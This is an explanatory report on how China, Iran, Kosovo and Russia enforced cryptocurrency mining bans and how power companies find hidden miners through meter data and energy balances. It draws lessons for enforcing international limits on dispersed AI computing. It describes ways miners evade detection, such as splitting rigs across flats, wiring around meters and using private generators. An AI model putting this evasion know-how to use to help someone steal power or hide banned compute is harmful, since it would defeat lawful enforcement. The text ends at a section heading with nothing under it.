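# State bans on cryptocurrency mining as precedents for policing distributed compute

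## Cryptocurrency mining, its electricity use, and the comparison with AI computing

Cryptocurrency mining means running computers to solve the puzzles that secure a digital currency, in return for new coins. Miners need little more than machines, electricity and an internet connection, so they can work in a warehouse beside a power station or in a spare room. Between 2019 and 2022, China, Iran and Kosovo banned or restricted mining, and their police, regulators and power companies then had to find the people who carried on. Researchers who study limits on artificial intelligence are now interested in these efforts because an operator could also spread AI computers over many small sites.

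### How mining works

Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep copies of a cryptocurrency's ledger, so a rule must determine who may add the next batch of transactions, or block. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the first and largest cryptocurrency, proposed a rule called proof-of-work. Whoever adds a block must show that they did computing work on it, and anyone who wants to alter an old entry must redo that work.

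A miner collects waiting transactions into a candidate block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the output falls below a set target, the miner wins and sends the block to everyone else. Otherwise, the miner changes the number and tries again. Checking a winning answer takes one calculation, but finding one took about 480 sextillion tries on average at the end of 2024, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The winner currently collects 3.125 new bitcoins plus the fees users attach to their transactions.

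Hash rate is the number of tries per second. A modern machine makes a few hundred trillion tries per second (terahashes per second, or TH/s). The whole Bitcoin network reached 796 million trillion (exahashes per second, or EH/s) at the end of 2024, and Hashrate Index, a mining data service, later put it at 894 EH/s.

Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty of the mining puzzle so that a block appears every ten minutes on average, however many machines are running. When a ban shuts down machines in one country, the puzzle gets easier and the same number of new coins is split among fewer machines. The machines still running, including those hidden in the country with the ban, therefore win more coins each.

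Early miners used ordinary personal computers, then graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and are also used for video games, scientific work and AI. Bitcoin miners have since replaced GPUs with application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which have the hash function built into the silicon and can compute nothing else. A mining machine, or rig, is now usually a box of ASICs.

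On 15 September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency and one designed to be mined with GPUs, gave up proof-of-work. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) reports that hash rates then jumped for other currencies mined with GPUs, in some cases by nearly the largest daily amount in the currency's history, but barely moved for Bitcoin, which is mined with ASICs. Owners had put their GPUs to the next-best use, which cancelled about 30% of the energy saving. An inspector can therefore tell what a room full of ASICs is for, but a room full of GPUs could have several uses, some of them legal.

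A miner working alone with one machine now has little chance of winning a block. The Antminer S21 XP, a current rig, makes 270 trillion tries a second, according to its manufacturer, Bitmain. That is about one part in 3.3 million of a network running at 894 EH/s, so at one block every ten minutes, its owner would wait about 63 years on average to win one. Miners therefore join mining pools. The pool's server gives each miner an easier version of the puzzle, counts partial solutions as evidence of work, and divides the winnings in proportion. Four pools (Foundry, Antpool, ViaBTC and F2Pool) controlled 78% of Bitcoin's hash rate in the second half of 2024. Pool operators can see the internet address of each machine that connects, and most estimates of mining by country rely on that data, which miners can distort by connecting through a proxy.

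### Power, energy and load

A kilowatt (kW) is a unit for the rate at which a machine draws electricity. Electricity bills list the total used, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). Dividing that total by the number of hours in the billing period gives the customer's average load. A month has about 730 hours, so a customer who uses 730 kWh in a month has an average load of about 1 kW.

A rig that draws 3.3 kW all month uses about 2,400 kWh (3.3 kW × 730 hours). An average American home, with an average load of about 1.2 kW, uses roughly 880 kWh a month, close to the 865 kWh that the US Energy Information Administration reports for 2024 in *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025). Adding one rig would raise that home's use to almost 3,300 kWh, nearly four times the normal amount. However, normal use varies widely by state. Customers in Louisiana, where air conditioning raises demand,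 use more than twice as much grid electricity as those in Hawaii, so a threshold that singles out a miner in one place would flag many households without mining rigs in another.

Load factor, the average load divided by the peak load, helps detect mining rigs because it shows how steadily a customer uses power. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the typical load factor at about 0.5. A rig that never stops has a load factor near 1. Suppose a shop averages 5 kW and peaks at 10 kW, which gives a load factor of 0.5. If the owner installs two rigs, the average rises to 11.6 kW and the peak to 16.6 kW, so the load factor rises to 0.7. A meter that takes hourly readings provides both the average and the peak without anyone entering the building.

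Bitcoin mining used an estimated 138 terawatt-hours (billion kWh) a year as of mid-2024, about 0.54% of the world's electricity. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports a preliminary Cambridge estimate of about 190 terawatt-hours a year for December 2025.

### Cheap power and small units

Miners choose where to operate based on electricity prices. Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues surveyed 49 mining firms for the Cambridge industry report and found that electricity made up over 80% of their cash operating costs. The median firm paid $45 per megawatt-hour, or 4.5 cents per kWh, compared with the 16.5 cents American households paid in 2024.

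The S21 XP draws 3.645 kW, or about 2,660 kWh a month. It earns roughly $321 a month at the rate Hashrate Index listed when a bitcoin cost about $77,700. An owner paying the American household price would spend $439 on electricity and lose $118. At the median miner's price, the electricity costs $120, leaving about $200 for the machine and other expenses. An owner who has bypassed the meter has the full $321 left for those expenses.

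On these figures, the S21 XP becomes unprofitable at about 12 cents per kWh. Older machines become unprofitable at much lower prices because they use more electricity for each try. A rig with the average efficiency that the Cambridge report estimated for mid-2024 would break even at just under 6 cents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance likewise bases its model of Bitcoin's electricity use on the assumption that miners run a machine only while its earnings cover its power. So a state that keeps electricity prices far below cost, or fails to collect payment, will attract miners and keep equipment in use that miners elsewhere have scrapped. Raising the price of power can drive out miners who pay for it, but not those who steal it.

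Miners also lose little by splitting up. A rig like the S21 XP is about 45 cm long and plugs into an ordinary network socket. Each rig works through the tries that the pool assigns it and exchanges no data with other rigs, so a thousand of them produce the same result in a thousand flats as in one hall. They also tolerate basic buildings and interruptions. Big sites exist because a large customer can negotiate a better price for power and spread the cost of cooling and staff over many rigs. A ban weakens those advantages because big sites are the easiest for officials to find. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) lists small, scattered operations and off-grid electricity among the main ways Chinese miners hid after the ban there.

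### The three states' measures

The main steps, with the reasons that governments gave at the time, were these:

- China, May 2021: a nationwide crackdown on mining, at first in the name of financial stability and then increasingly of energy use and carbon emissions.
- Iran, 2019: mining became legal under licence and at a higher electricity price, to keep miners off subsidised power.
- Iran, May 2021: a ban of about four months, to relieve a power shortage that was causing blackouts.
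- Kosovo, January 2022: a ban on all mining, to save electricity during an energy crisis.

A government's reason for banning mining affects what counts as success. A ban meant to relieve a power shortage succeeds when miners leave the country, but one meant to cut carbon emissions may not if they restart the same machines on coal power abroad.

### Why AI governance takes an interest

AI computing consists of training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers over a huge quantity of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training has differed most sharply from mining. The chips in a conventional training run must constantly share their updates with one another, so developers have packed thousands of them into one building with very fast connections. In 2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, as much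 power as 30,000 mining rigs and far too much to conceal in a flat.

Most proposals for limiting AI depend on this concentration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of training. The paper argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier work takes thousands of them. The draft treaty would limit any one place outside a monitored facility to 16 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models, so inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training.

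AI computing may not stay this concentrated. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer training methods in which separate groups of chips work alone for a while and then compare results, which can cut communication by up to a factor of 500. Startups had already used such methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one of those runs, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Inference is even easier to distribute because, once a model fits on a machine or a small cluster, each copy can answer requests without communicating with the others, much as each mining rig works through its own guesses.

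The models trained in these scattered runs, however, did worse on tests than others of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues think it unclear how much that reveals about the method's potential. They also point out that distributing a training run does not reduce the computing it needs. Anyone who wants to match the leading companies must still obtain a very large number of chips, and a limit on chip sales could catch them at that stage, before the chips use any electricity.

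If the chips are already in circulation, though, enforcers face a problem similar to that of finding cryptocurrency miners in Iran or Kosovo. In a paper on finding hidden AI sites through electricity data, Parshall estimates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling would draw about 26 kW around the clock, roughly as much as 20 American homes or eight mining rigs. A satellite will not detect a load that small, but a power company might, and power companies have spent years looking for miners of that size and smaller.

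George and colleagues also compare cryptocurrency mining with AI, from an energy policy perspective. Miners moved their equipment abroad or put it to other uses when government or currency rules changed, and the paper's authors expect AI to be hard to regulate for similar reasons. AI data centres may be harder to move than mining farms, but their owners can send work to another country over a network, and the chips have many uses.

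The bans are an imperfect test of whether a state can enforce a limit on computing done at small, dispersed sites. The questions are what they show about how many hidden sites an enforcer can find, by which methods and at what cost, and how much of that would still hold if the machines were running AI.

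## Writing the ban and closing the large sites: China in 2021

The wording of a mining rule determines what an inspector has to prove. Under a total ban, the inspector only has to find a running rig. Under a licence system, the inspector must also check the owner's papers, and a size threshold means measuring the operation. A punitive electricity price requires no visit once the power company knows which customers are mining. Governments have tried all four on cryptocurrency miners, and China moved from higher prices to a total ban in less than a year.

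### Choosing a rule

A total ban is the simplest rule to apply to Bitcoin mining, because the owner of a room full of ASICs has no innocent explanation for them. It is not simple to apply to GPUs, which have many lawful uses. A ban also deprives the government of information, because nobody registers an illegal business. Operators who would have accepted a licence or a higher price must now leave or hide.

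Licensing preserves the state's information about miners, because each legal miner provides a name, an address and a meter to read. Any unlicensed site is illegal, whatever its size. Iran adopted licensing in 2019. The weakness of licensing is that unlicensed miners can pay less for power than licensed ones. A current rig uses about $120 of electricity a month at the median miner's price, so an operator who runs 100 rigs on stolen power saves about $12,000 a month by staying unlicensed. Raising the licensed price to protect the grid increases that saving.

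Thresholds let an enforcer ignore the smallest operators. Under rules that took effect in Russia in November 2024, individuals could mine without registering as long as they used no more than 6,000 kWh a month, which the billing meter already measures. That is an average load of 8.2 kW, enough for two current rigs but not three. However, someone with 100 rigs can stay within the limit by putting two in each of 50 flats, under 50 names, and lose very little output. A relative test can catch some of these flats. As Parshall notes in the paper on hidden AI sites, a Russian flat that uses more than 30–40% of its building's electricity prompts an inspection.

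Besides setting the threshold, Russia had by 26 June 2026 banned mining completely in ten regions until 15 March 2031, according to Москва 24's *Криптомайнинг в Московском регионе предложили запретить с 1 июля* (2026), a news report on a proposal to ban mining in the Moscow region too from 1 July. A regional ban is cruder than a threshold, but it removes the advantage of splitting a farm into small lots, at least inside the region.

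The draft AI treaty described earlier also uses a threshold, 16 H100-equivalents. To prevent owners from splitting a cluster to stay under it, the treaty would count chips as one cluster if they share a location, are networked so that they can work on the same job, or have links between them that carry more than 25 gigabits per second. Parshall points out that nobody can enforce the limit on connection speed at the point of sale. A site with 16 chips would use about 19,000 kWh a month, three times the Russian limit for individuals, so a power company would have more evidence of it than of a pair of mining rigs.

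A government can penalize mining by raising the price of electricity on the bills that miners already receive. Inner Mongolia, a coal-rich region in northern China, tried a mild version of this in August 2020. Its industry department told the regional power company to withdraw discounted electricity from 21 mining farms, including farms belonging to Bitmain and to the state-owned operator China Telecom. The change added about 0.1 yuan (1.5 US cents) to each kWh, as the cryptocurrency news site The Block reported in *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region* (2020). Mining continued, and Inner Mongolia was still one of China's four main mining provinces the following spring.

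Miners can also mistake a surcharge for permission to mine. In 2022 the eastern province of Zhejiang announced a surcharge of 0.5 yuan per kWh on mining, which was already illegal, and people began to ask whether the government had changed its mind. Officials in the provincial capital, Hangzhou, had to explain that the surcharge was a penalty and did not permit mining, according to Forkast, a news site that covers cryptocurrency in Asia.

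### From a statement to a shutdown

China had restricted cryptocurrency trading since 2017 but left mining alone. In February 2021 Inner Mongolia published draft rules against new mining projects, and existing farms could carry on. Then, on 21 May, the Financial Stability and Development Committee of the State Council, China's central government, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. This was a statement of intent. The provinces wrote the orders that closed the farms, in the sequence that George and colleagues set out in their study of the ban:

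- 25 May: Inner Mongolia published eight measures against mining.
- 9 June: officials in Xinjiang, in the far west, ordered mining at industrial plants to stop.
- 12 June: the energy bureau of Yunnan, in the south-west, said it would cut power to miners and shut any firm that broke the new rules.
- 18 June: Sichuan, Yunnan's neighbour, ordered electricity companies to find mining projects and stop supplying them at once, and barred local authorities from approving new ones.

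Inner Mongolia had also just opened a platform where the public could report miners, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021).

Sichuan acted last, almost a month after the committee's statement. Its many hydropower dams produce more electricity in the rainy season than local customers need, so miners had hoped that its government would tolerate them. Ye and Feng reported in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining* that the June order reversed a lenient stance. The timing made the order hurt miners more, because they used to move to Sichuan and Yunnan for the rainy season. The two provinces together held about 63% of China's hash rate in the wet summer months, against 30% in the dry winter.

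The Sichuan notice listed 26 suspected mining projects identified by the provincial branch of State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's power network. Local governments were to check them and shut them down by 20 June, two days after the order. Forkast reported this from a Chinese cryptocurrency outlet that relied on unnamed sources, while copies of the notice circulated on social media. A former miner confirmed it to the news agency whose report Hong Kong Free Press (2021) carried. The state-run newspaper China Daily later described the same list in *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021), which explained that the projects were to be closed only if officials confirmed that they were mining. The business magazine Caixin reported in *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) that another circulating document set 25 June as the deadline for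 inspections.

The power company in Sichuan already knew or suspected which large customers were mining, so the government did not have to start by searching for them. It only had to ask the company for their names and tell it to stop supplying them.

Chinese activity in the mining-pool data fell sharply in May and June and reached zero in July and August. That zero is weak evidence on its own, because miners can use proxies to hide their location. However, the hash rate of the whole Bitcoin network, which can be estimated without knowing where miners are, also fell by about as much as George and colleagues would expect if the machines attributed to China had stopped. Most of them evidently did stop, at least for the summer, though some mining resumed later in the year.

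### The September notice

The national rule came after most of this had happened. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's economic planning agency, and ten other bodies signed a notice on "rectifying" mining (No. 1283 of 2021) on 3 September and published it on 24 September. It turned the provincial orders into a standing system, with measures aimed at investment, electricity, finance and attempts to disguise mining.

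The agencies banned all new mining projects and told local governments to speed up the closure of existing ones on a timetable. They also classed mining as an industry "to be eliminated", a category that China uses for obsolete or heavily polluting production. Under older rules, that label bars new investment, requires banks to recover loans and allows the authorities to raise a firm's electricity price while it winds down.

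Several of the electricity measures blocked ways around a disconnection. Power companies had to check new applications for supply so that a mining farm shut down in one county could not sign up in the next. Miners lost access to the wholesale power market. Generators could not supply miners through the grid or over a private line, and the agencies singled out small hydropower companies, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). A small dam wired directly to mining rigs is a serious gap in a ban that depends on the grid company, because none of that electricity passes through the company's meters. George and colleagues suggest that such dams are one reason Sichuan, alone among the four main provinces, showed no fall in electricity use after the ban.

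Yunnan acted on the same problem. By the end of September, its energy authority had identified 246 small and medium-sized hydropower stations and told them to stop supplying miners, according to Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*. The authority said the illegal supply had been eliminated, but this was its assessment of its own work.

Penalties for generators could be small. In May 2022 regulators fined a hydropower plant in Hubei, in central China, 43,493 yuan (about $6,500) for selling power to miners, and confiscated the 21,747 yuan it had earned from them, Forkast reported. The fine was almost exactly twice the income. Under such penalties, a plant with no other buyer for its electricity would keep the income if it escaped detection and have a net loss of twice that amount if caught. The sale would lose money on average only if the chance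 of being caught were above one in three.

For existing miners, the notice added a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kWh (a little under 5 US cents at the time) during the winding-down period and let provinces charge more. By a rough calculation, 0.30 yuan was only about a tenth of what a good rig earned per kWh. In November 2021 a bitcoin sold for about $60,000, miners were sharing about 900 new coins a day, and the network was making roughly 160 million trillion tries a second (160 EH/s). A rig making 110 trillion tries a second and drawing 3.25 kW would have brought in revenue of about $37 a day from 78 kWh of electricity, or 48 cents per kWh.

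Some provinces evidently saw the difficulty. Inner Mongolia set its surcharge at 1 yuan per kWh and Sichuan at 2 yuan (about 31 cents). Added to an ordinary commercial price of 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, Sichuan's surcharge would have left the owner of that rig only a few cents per kWh, and the owner of an older rig nothing.

Forkast reported a harsher variant from Guizhou, in the south-west. When officials there found a mine, they charged it 2 yuan for every kWh it had used while in operation. For a rig using 2,400 kWh a month, that comes to 4,800 yuan, or more than $700, for each month of past mining. Unlike an ordinary surcharge, a backdated charge gives miners a reason to stop before anyone finds them. But officials can only calculate it if they have a record of how much power the mine used, and there is no such record if the miner has bypassed the meter.

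To find the remaining sites, the agencies told local authorities to analyse unusual patterns in electricity use and in generators' output to the grid, and to inspect large users in person. Huang's *China cracking down on cryptocurrency 'mining'* reported that local authorities also had to list working projects, with each one's parent company, size, hash rate and power consumption. Officials combined this with internet data. When an internet address connected to a mining pool, they identified the company using the address and then the building. Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations* reported that officials in Zhejiang traced mining to government agencies, businesses and schools.

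Some mining projects had already presented themselves as cloud-computing firms or data centres, partly to escape regulation, according to *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*, an article on the state-run news site Huanqiu. This could also get them tax breaks and cheap power from local governments keen on the digital economy. The September notice prohibited mining under the name of a data centre and brought data-centre operators into a system of written pledges.

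Shanghai put the pledges into practice in June 2022, when it told every data-centre operator to search its own facilities, stop any mining by itself or its customers, and return by 25 June a stamped promise not to mine. Under 上海市经济信息化委's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), the order from the city's economy and information technology commission, operators that broke the promise faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. A pledge does not itself reveal hidden rigs, but it gives operators a reason to look for them, and operators can walk through the building and see their customers' contracts.

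The notice had a lower legal rank than a law or regulation, and it did not make mining a crime. Courts gave it more force by refusing to protect miners' contracts. In one case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model for lower courts, a company sought 5.3 million yuan for mining income lost through power cuts at the site hosting its machines. A Beijing court held the hosting agreement void because it violated public order, and dismissed the claim. In another case, a buyer of three faulty rigs asked a Sichuan court to cancel the purchase, and the court ordered each side to return what it had received.

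These rulings make a hidden site riskier to run. A miner who keeps machines in someone else's building can no longer sue if the host stops paying, switches off the power or keeps the coins. Going to court may also expose the site. After one contract dispute, a Beijing court told planning officials in Sichuan what it had learned, and they had the mines demolished.

### Why the large sites closed within weeks

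Geographic concentration made the ban much easier to enforce. Nearly 90% of Chinese Bitcoin mining took place in Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia, so four provincial governments could reach almost all of it. The farms there were large enough that their electricity suppliers knew about them. Inner Mongolia had already listed 21 farms with discounted electricity in order to raise their prices in 2020, and that list also identified sites to shut in 2021.

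State-owned companies ran the grid in all four provinces. A mining farm drawing 50 megawatts holds about 15,000 rigs behind a single connection, so the grid company can stop them all with one switch. If the same rigs were placed in pairs in flats, the company would have to make 7,500 disconnections, each of which would also cut off a household. The farm's owner cannot easily turn to another supplier or generate 50 megawatts on site. State Grid also passed orders down its own hierarchy and later sent renewed notices telling every provincial branch to remove miners from the network, according to Hashrate Index's *Chinese Officials Make New Efforts to Shut Down Bitcoin Miners*.

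Local officials had their own reasons to act. China sets each province targets for total energy use and for energy used per unit of output. On 3 June 2021 the NDRC issued its most serious warning to nine provinces that were missing their targets, including Xinjiang and Yunnan. Xinjiang ordered action against miners six days later, and Yunnan did so nine days later. The warnings may have led those two to act sooner, but they cannot fully explain the provincial crackdowns, because Inner Mongolia and Sichuan also acted against miners and neither was among the nine.

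The September notice made stopping new mining projects one of the criteria for judging how well a local government was saving energy, according to *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua. Provincial governments took overall responsibility, and cities and counties had to carry out the work. An official with an energy target to meet had good reason to close a mining farm, because it used a great deal of power and employed few people.

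The sites also closed quickly partly because the ban was a surprise. George and colleagues found no change in electricity use or in exports of mining equipment before the announcement, which suggests that few owners had prepared. An owner with thousands of rigs and two days' notice could not have scattered them among hundreds of secret sites. Many owners instead packed up their rigs and looked for a buyer or a host abroad.

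### Protected and overlooked sites

The same dependence on local officials was a weakness where officials gained from mining. The best-known case is Xiao Yi, who was Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, in the south-eastern province of Jiangxi (not the larger Fuzhou on the coast), from 2017 to 2021. Xiao had promoted the digital economy there and helped mining companies. Wang reported in *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption* that the Party's anti-corruption body expelled him in November 2021, the first time it had expelled anyone over corruption linked to mining.

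In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He took more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). ForkLog's *Former Jiangxi official Yi Xiao sentenced to life in prison for corruption* dates the bribes back to 2008, before Bitcoin existed, so mining cannot account for all of the money or the whole life sentence.

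The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) traces the affair back to more than three years before the arrest, when mining was legal and many local governments were trying to attract it, so the case does not show that an official kept a farm running in defiance of the 2021 ban. It does show a limit on detection by electricity data. When the most powerful person in a city supports a mine, the local power company can know exactly where it is and still do nothing. Only someone higher up can close it, which in this case meant a national body with the power to end officials' careers.

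In the autumn of 2021, investigators in Zhejiang and neighbouring Jiangsu also found hundreds of miners drawing power at the state's own institutions, as Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reported. An employee who plugs a rig into the office supply pays nothing for the power, so a surcharge falls on the employer. The rig may also be hard to detect because the meter serves the whole institution.

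In November the NDRC held a special meeting on mining and warned state-owned companies to stop. It also gave provinces and cities more responsibility for investigating local companies, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps*. CoinDesk (2021) reported that the agency was considering punitive prices for companies that mined with electricity sold at household rates. The NDRC still needed to warn state-owned companies six months after the crackdown began, so it had not yet secured their compliance.

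By then many of the big farms had gone, and a growing number of people were mining at home or in small workshops, often with GPUs and for currencies other than Bitcoin, according to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021). Jiangsu's authorities had found more than 4,500 internet addresses that they linked to mining, 21% of them inside government agencies, public schools and enterprises. All the addresses together used about 260,000 kWh a day, an average load of 2.4 kW each, which is less than a single modern Bitcoin rig draws.

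## Finding hidden miners from electricity data

Chinese officials had to look for abnormal electricity use to find the rigs that remained in homes, workshops and offices, because a list of large customers would not reveal them. Power companies in other countries already had experience detecting such use, because cannabis growers had been stealing electricity from them for years.

A power company can search for hidden miners in two ways. It can screen each customer's meter data for signs of mining, which works on miners who use their own meters. To find miners who bypass their meters, it can carry out an energy balance, comparing the power that enters part of the network with the total that customers' meters record there. Neither method works well against a hosted site, where the miner draws power through a larger customer's meter.

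### Screening each customer's meter

The simplest test is how much electricity a customer uses. For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) gave police lists of homes with high monthly use to help them look for cannabis growers. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the threshold fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023, or from an average load of 9.6 kW to 3.8 kW. British Columbia's safety rules used almost the same figure as SMUD's 2023 threshold, flagging any home that averaged 93 kWh a day, or about 3.9 kW.

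An average American home with one 3.3 kW rig uses about 3,300 kWh a month, which is above the later Sacramento threshold but less than half the 2014 one. With two rigs the home would use about 5,700 kWh, so in 2014 it would have taken a third to put it on the list. A rig alone uses about 2,400 kWh, so a flat whose other appliances use less than 400 kWh stays below even the later threshold. An operator could in theory rent empty flats and put one rig in each, but a current rig earns only about $320 a month, which would not cover the rent in most cities.

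Hourly readings also show how electricity use varies through the day. Suppose a home averages 1.2 kW, peaks at 6 kW and falls to 0.3 kW at night. Running one 3.3 kW rig constantly raises its load factor (average load divided by peak load) from 0.2 to 0.48, which is still no higher than that of a typical business. The overnight minimum is a clearer sign, because it rises from 0.3 to 3.6 kW and stays there every night of the year. Cannabis lamps produce a different pattern. Growers in British Columbia typically lit them for 18 hours a day for one month, then 12 hours a day for the next two. A miner can imitate an ordinary household by switching the rig off at night, but loses income for every hour it is off.

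A third test compares customers' electricity use with their own past use. An electricity cooperative in Kentucky examines accounts that use more than 150% of what they used in the same period a year earlier. One rig takes an average home to about 375%, but a business with an average load above 6.6 kW can add a rig without crossing the limit, and a business that averages 20 kW can add three. A new tenant has no past use to compare. When police raided four rented premises in the Malaysian state of Johor in July 2026, the 71 mining machines inside had been running for only about a month, according to Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026).

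The Kentucky cooperative also checks accounts whose use has halved, and Light, the power company in Rio de Janeiro, treats a 20% fall over a quarter as a warning. A sudden fall in recorded use can mean that someone has wired appliances around the meter. Smart meters, which send readings to the company automatically, can also raise an alarm when someone tampers with them or they stop communicating.

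None of this helps if the miner leaves the meter untouched and connects the rigs to the supply cable upstream of it, because the meter then records only the ordinary household load, such as lights and a fridge. Some thieves have no meter to screen. In Spain, the power company Endesa (2026) reported that nearly 60% of the fraud cases it finds are direct connections by people with no contract.

### The energy balance

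To find power that no meter records, a company needs a measurement further up the network. The neighbourhood transformer, which lowers the voltage for a group of customers, is the most useful place for it. The calculation, with invented figures for one month, goes like this:

1. The meter on the transformer records 100,000 kWh going out to customers.
2. The customers' own meters add up to 90,000 kWh.
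3. Engineers estimate that 3,000 kWh turned into heat in the wires. They call this technical loss.
4. The remaining 7,000 kWh went somewhere that nobody is paying for. Three rigs would use about that much.

A miner who pays for power adds the same amount to the electricity supplied and the electricity billed, so the difference between them does not change. An energy balance therefore cannot reveal a paying miner, no matter how many rigs are running or how strange the pattern of use is.

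The method's accuracy depends on the estimate of technical losses. Those losses rise with the square of the current, so a calculation from half-hourly averages misses the effect of short peaks. In a British study that Parshall cites, which used readings from 100 real smart meters on modelled networks, half-hourly data understated losses by 9–24%. Losses there were about 4% of the electricity supplied, so the error was 0.4–1% of supply. On the transformer in the example, that is at most 1,000 kWh, less than half a rig's monthly use. On a feeder serving 1,300 average American homes, the same percentage would equal the consumption of two to five rigs. Small thefts are therefore harder to detect from measurements taken further up the network.

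China's grid companies use the balance as a routine alarm. State Grid, the larger of the two main ones, calculates a monthly loss rate for each transformer district, the area that one transformer serves. It accepts rates between 0 and 7% and flags districts above that. Suppose a district normally loses 3% and somebody starts stealing 19,000 kWh a month, about what eight rigs consume. The theft has to add more than four percentage points to set off the alarm, which happens only if the district's supply is below about 475,000 kWh a month, enough for roughly 540 American homes. For a single rig, the limit is about 60,000 kWh, or 68 homes.

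A lower limit on losses makes theft easier to detect. State Grid's Jiangsu branch lowered its limit from 10% in 2013 to 5% in 2015, then began setting a separate limit for each district based on its expected technical losses. With a 5% limit, the eight-rig theft would show up in a district twice as large as with a 10% limit.

Companies can also look for a sudden jump in losses instead of a high level. A constant error in the estimate of technical losses does not hide a jump. But a rig that runs continuously produces only one jump, when its owner switches it on, and the company cannot detect it if it installed its transformer meter afterward. Timing also matters more with this method, because readings taken at slightly different moments can produce false differences.

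Under good conditions, the method can detect very small draws of power. Parshall cites a test by Sau and colleagues that used data from a real feeder and a more elaborate calculation than a simple balance. The smallest theft they could identify was about 400 watts, an eighth of what a rig draws, and they could reliably locate thefts of 1 kW or more. Parshall found no measurement of the smallest theft a utility can detect with an ordinary balance on a whole feeder.

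A high loss rate points to a group of customers, but investigators must still find the right building. In a Chinese case reported in May 2026, a State Grid unit noticed unusually high losses in one transformer district. Its staff compared the customers' past load curves, then checked along the line with infrared thermometers and electrical testers.

The following table shows what each method can do against different kinds of miner.

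| How the miner gets power | Meter screening | Energy balance |
|---|---|---|
| Pays through their own meter | Works if use is high, steady or growing fast | Does not work |
| Has a meter but wires the rigs around it | Works only if there is a tamper alarm or a drop in recorded use | Works if the theft exceeds the error in estimated losses |
| Taps the line without an account | Does not work | Works if the theft exceeds the error in estimated losses |
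| Pays through a larger customer's meter | Works only if the host's use changes noticeably | Does not work |
| Runs a private generator | Does not work | Does not work |

### Miners who paid the wrong price: Chelan County and Irkutsk

Unauthorized miners in Chelan County, Washington, mostly paid their bills, but they ran industrial loads in homes without the approval of the county's public utility and at household rates. The utility looked for large, sustained rises in electricity use, a method power companies had earlier used to find cannabis growers. By March 2018, when it stopped accepting applications for new high-density loads such as mining, it had identified 28 unauthorized operations and shut down 19 of them. Local news reports differ on how often it found new ones after that, with one giving a rate of two or three a day and another about three a week.

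These miners were easy to catch by screening because all their power went through their own meters. Their loads could also damage equipment built for ordinary homes, so the utility had a reason to act even when customers paid on time. It could disconnect or fine them for exceeding the capacity of their connection, and it also charged for wear on its equipment.

In Irkutsk, a region of Siberia, the main problem was also mining at the household price. A Russian deputy energy minister said in 2022 that engineers there began by estimating loads at substations, and that electricity companies looked for growth in use and changes in its daily pattern. When a flat used more than 30–40% of its building's electricity, an inspector visited, and the company either recalculated the bill at the business price or sued.

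That test is much stricter in a small building than in a large one. If every flat averaged 1.2 kW, like an American home, one rig would take a flat past the 30% threshold in a building of nine flats. In a building of 50 flats, a miner would need eight rigs to pass it. The threshold would be easier to reach where flats use less power, but a miner who chose a large enough building could hide several machines.

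The region's electricity retailer found more than 1,000 cases between the start of 2021 and early December, by which time it had filed 85 lawsuits and won nine. Over the five years to August 2023, it filed 1,491 lawsuits, of which courts had granted 855. In one successful lawsuit, the court accepted an inspection and usage records as sufficient proof against the owner of a cottage that used up to 90,000 kWh a month, 20 times the local average. If a company can win using its own billing data, it can recover its money without seizing the machines.

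Illegal mining evidently continued despite those cases. In August 2025 the retailer estimated that the region had more than 8,000 illegal mining points and said the true number was much higher. This suggests that after years of screening and lawsuits, the company still believed it was missing many miners. The estimate does not show that mining had grown eightfold, because it covers all suspected sites, while the earlier figure counts only cases found in one year.

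### Miners who stole power: Malaysia and Kuwait

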